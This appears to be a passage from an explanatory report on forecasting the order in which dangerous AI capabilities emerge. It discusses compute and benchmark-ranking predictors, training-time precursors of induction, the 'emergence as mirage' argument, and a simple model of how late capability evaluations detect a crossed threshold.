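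### Predicting from compute and from weaker models

The most familiar predictor other than human difficulty is training compute, the amount of computation that developers use to train a model. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked what had driven the past decade's progress, they put the falling cost of computing ahead of four other inputs, though Grace and colleagues stress that the answers varied widely and that every input seemed to matter. Compute helps to predict how capable a model will be overall, but not whether it will be better at hacking or at biology. It is therefore more useful for predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge than for predicting their order.

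Capability indices such as Ho and colleagues' scale rank benchmarks using only AI results, but they are least reliable for capabilities that models don't yet have.

The scores of weaker models are a simpler guide to how benchmarks will rank later. When Epoch AI's survey began, the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench, 24.5% on OSWorld and 2% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. The forecasters expected the benchmarks to finish 2025 in that order. They finished at 80.9%, 82%, 72.6% and 40.7%, so five of the six pairs kept their order, and the pair that switched, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, finished about one percentage point apart. Copying the existing ranking would have predicted the final order as well as the 421 forecasters did. A ranking by human time would probably have put OSWorld first, since its typical task takes people about two minutes,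 but it finished third.

Four benchmarks are a tiny sample, but the result fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that some models' failures predict other models' failures well.

### Signals inside training

A developer can also watch for changes inside a model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For instance, if "Smith" followed "Agent" once, a model with this ability predicts "Smith" after the next "Agent". Previous research had shown that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous word, forms before induction does.

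Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting values. The time at which a simpler component formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

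Howe then set the rule in advance and tested it on new models. It predicted the right interval for all 10 models with a different design and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But in a language where looking back at the previous word was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm for all 10 models that could not learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required the first signs of copying in the model's output.

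Across 80 runs, induction took about 1.19 times as long to appear as the warning did. If the same ratio held for a large model and the warning came five months into training, the ability would appear about a month later. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold. Howe tested one harmless ability in very small models, and most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. A company training its largest model also has only one run, with no comparison runs in which the capability cannot form.

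Even a perfect signal of this kind would show only that one capability is about to appear in the current model, whereas human difficulty is meant to predict the order in which capabilities emerge. To predict which of two capabilities will emerge first from such signals, developers would need a precursor for each that is visible early enough.

### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

If capabilities appear without warning, no trend can predict their order. Researchers have reported many abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

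Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes them all. If each step succeeds independently, the score changes as follows:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the model's success rate per step from 70% to 80% is a considerable improvement, but it barely changes the share of tasks the model completes. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases that share dramatically. Evaluators who score each step could see the increase coming, which is a good reason to give partial credit.

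Sudden jumps can still be harmful, because many dangerous capabilities achieve little in the real world unless every step succeeds. An attack that gets through nine of ten defences, for example, may achieve little. Smooth progress on the individual steps can therefore produce a rapid rise in successful attacks.

Jumps can also occur with graded scores, not just pass-or-fail ones. Howe examined saved versions of five publicly available language models and measured how much better each predicted a repeated sequence than a new one. This graded score rose from 0.02 to 9.7 between one saved version and the next, which had been trained on about twice as much text. The simpler component had already formed in the earlier version. An ability can therefore emerge abruptly and still be predictable if researchers know what to look for.

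Sudden emergence is a particular problem for forecasts based on weaker models, because scores near zero don't show how far away success is. Forecasts based on human task difficulty avoid this problem, but they can't predict whether a capability will emerge gradually or abruptly.

### Would tests notice in time?

A forecast of order also affects which dangers evaluators can detect. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that an AI system fails every test above its true level. Whether tests below that level reveal what the system can do depends on how many there are and how good they are.

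If tests are equally sensitive at all levels, the chance that they have revealed a model's crossing of a threshold is:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−k × d)

Here d is how far the model's true ability has passed the threshold, and k is the sensitivity of the tests. When the model crosses the threshold, d and the chance of detection are both zero. Tests of this kind therefore always detect the crossing late, and more sensitive tests can shorten the delay but cannot eliminate it.

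If d is measured in doublings of the time horizon and k is 1, evaluators have a 63% chance of detecting the capability within one doubling after it emerges and an 86% chance within two. The average delay is one doubling, or four months at the pace in the example. An alert threshold below the critical one helps allow for this delay. If it is two doublings lower, evaluators have an 86% chance of a warning by the time the model reaches the critical level.

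With a quarter of that sensitivity, the chance of a warning falls to 39% and the average delay grows to 16 months. Sensitivity could easily be that low in a domain where evaluators expected no danger for years and so built few difficult tests. These values of k are invented, and the single scale assumes, without testing it, that dangers in different domains share an order. But the formula shows how predicting the wrong order can delay or prevent a warning, because the capability that arrives unexpectedly early also has the weakest tests.

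Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators divide their effort between tests near models' current level and tests for more severe dangers, so that no level goes entirely untested. The same reasoning applies across domains. In the example of A and B, an evaluator who trusted the forecast and built tests only for A would have no tests for B in the 18% of cases where B came first.
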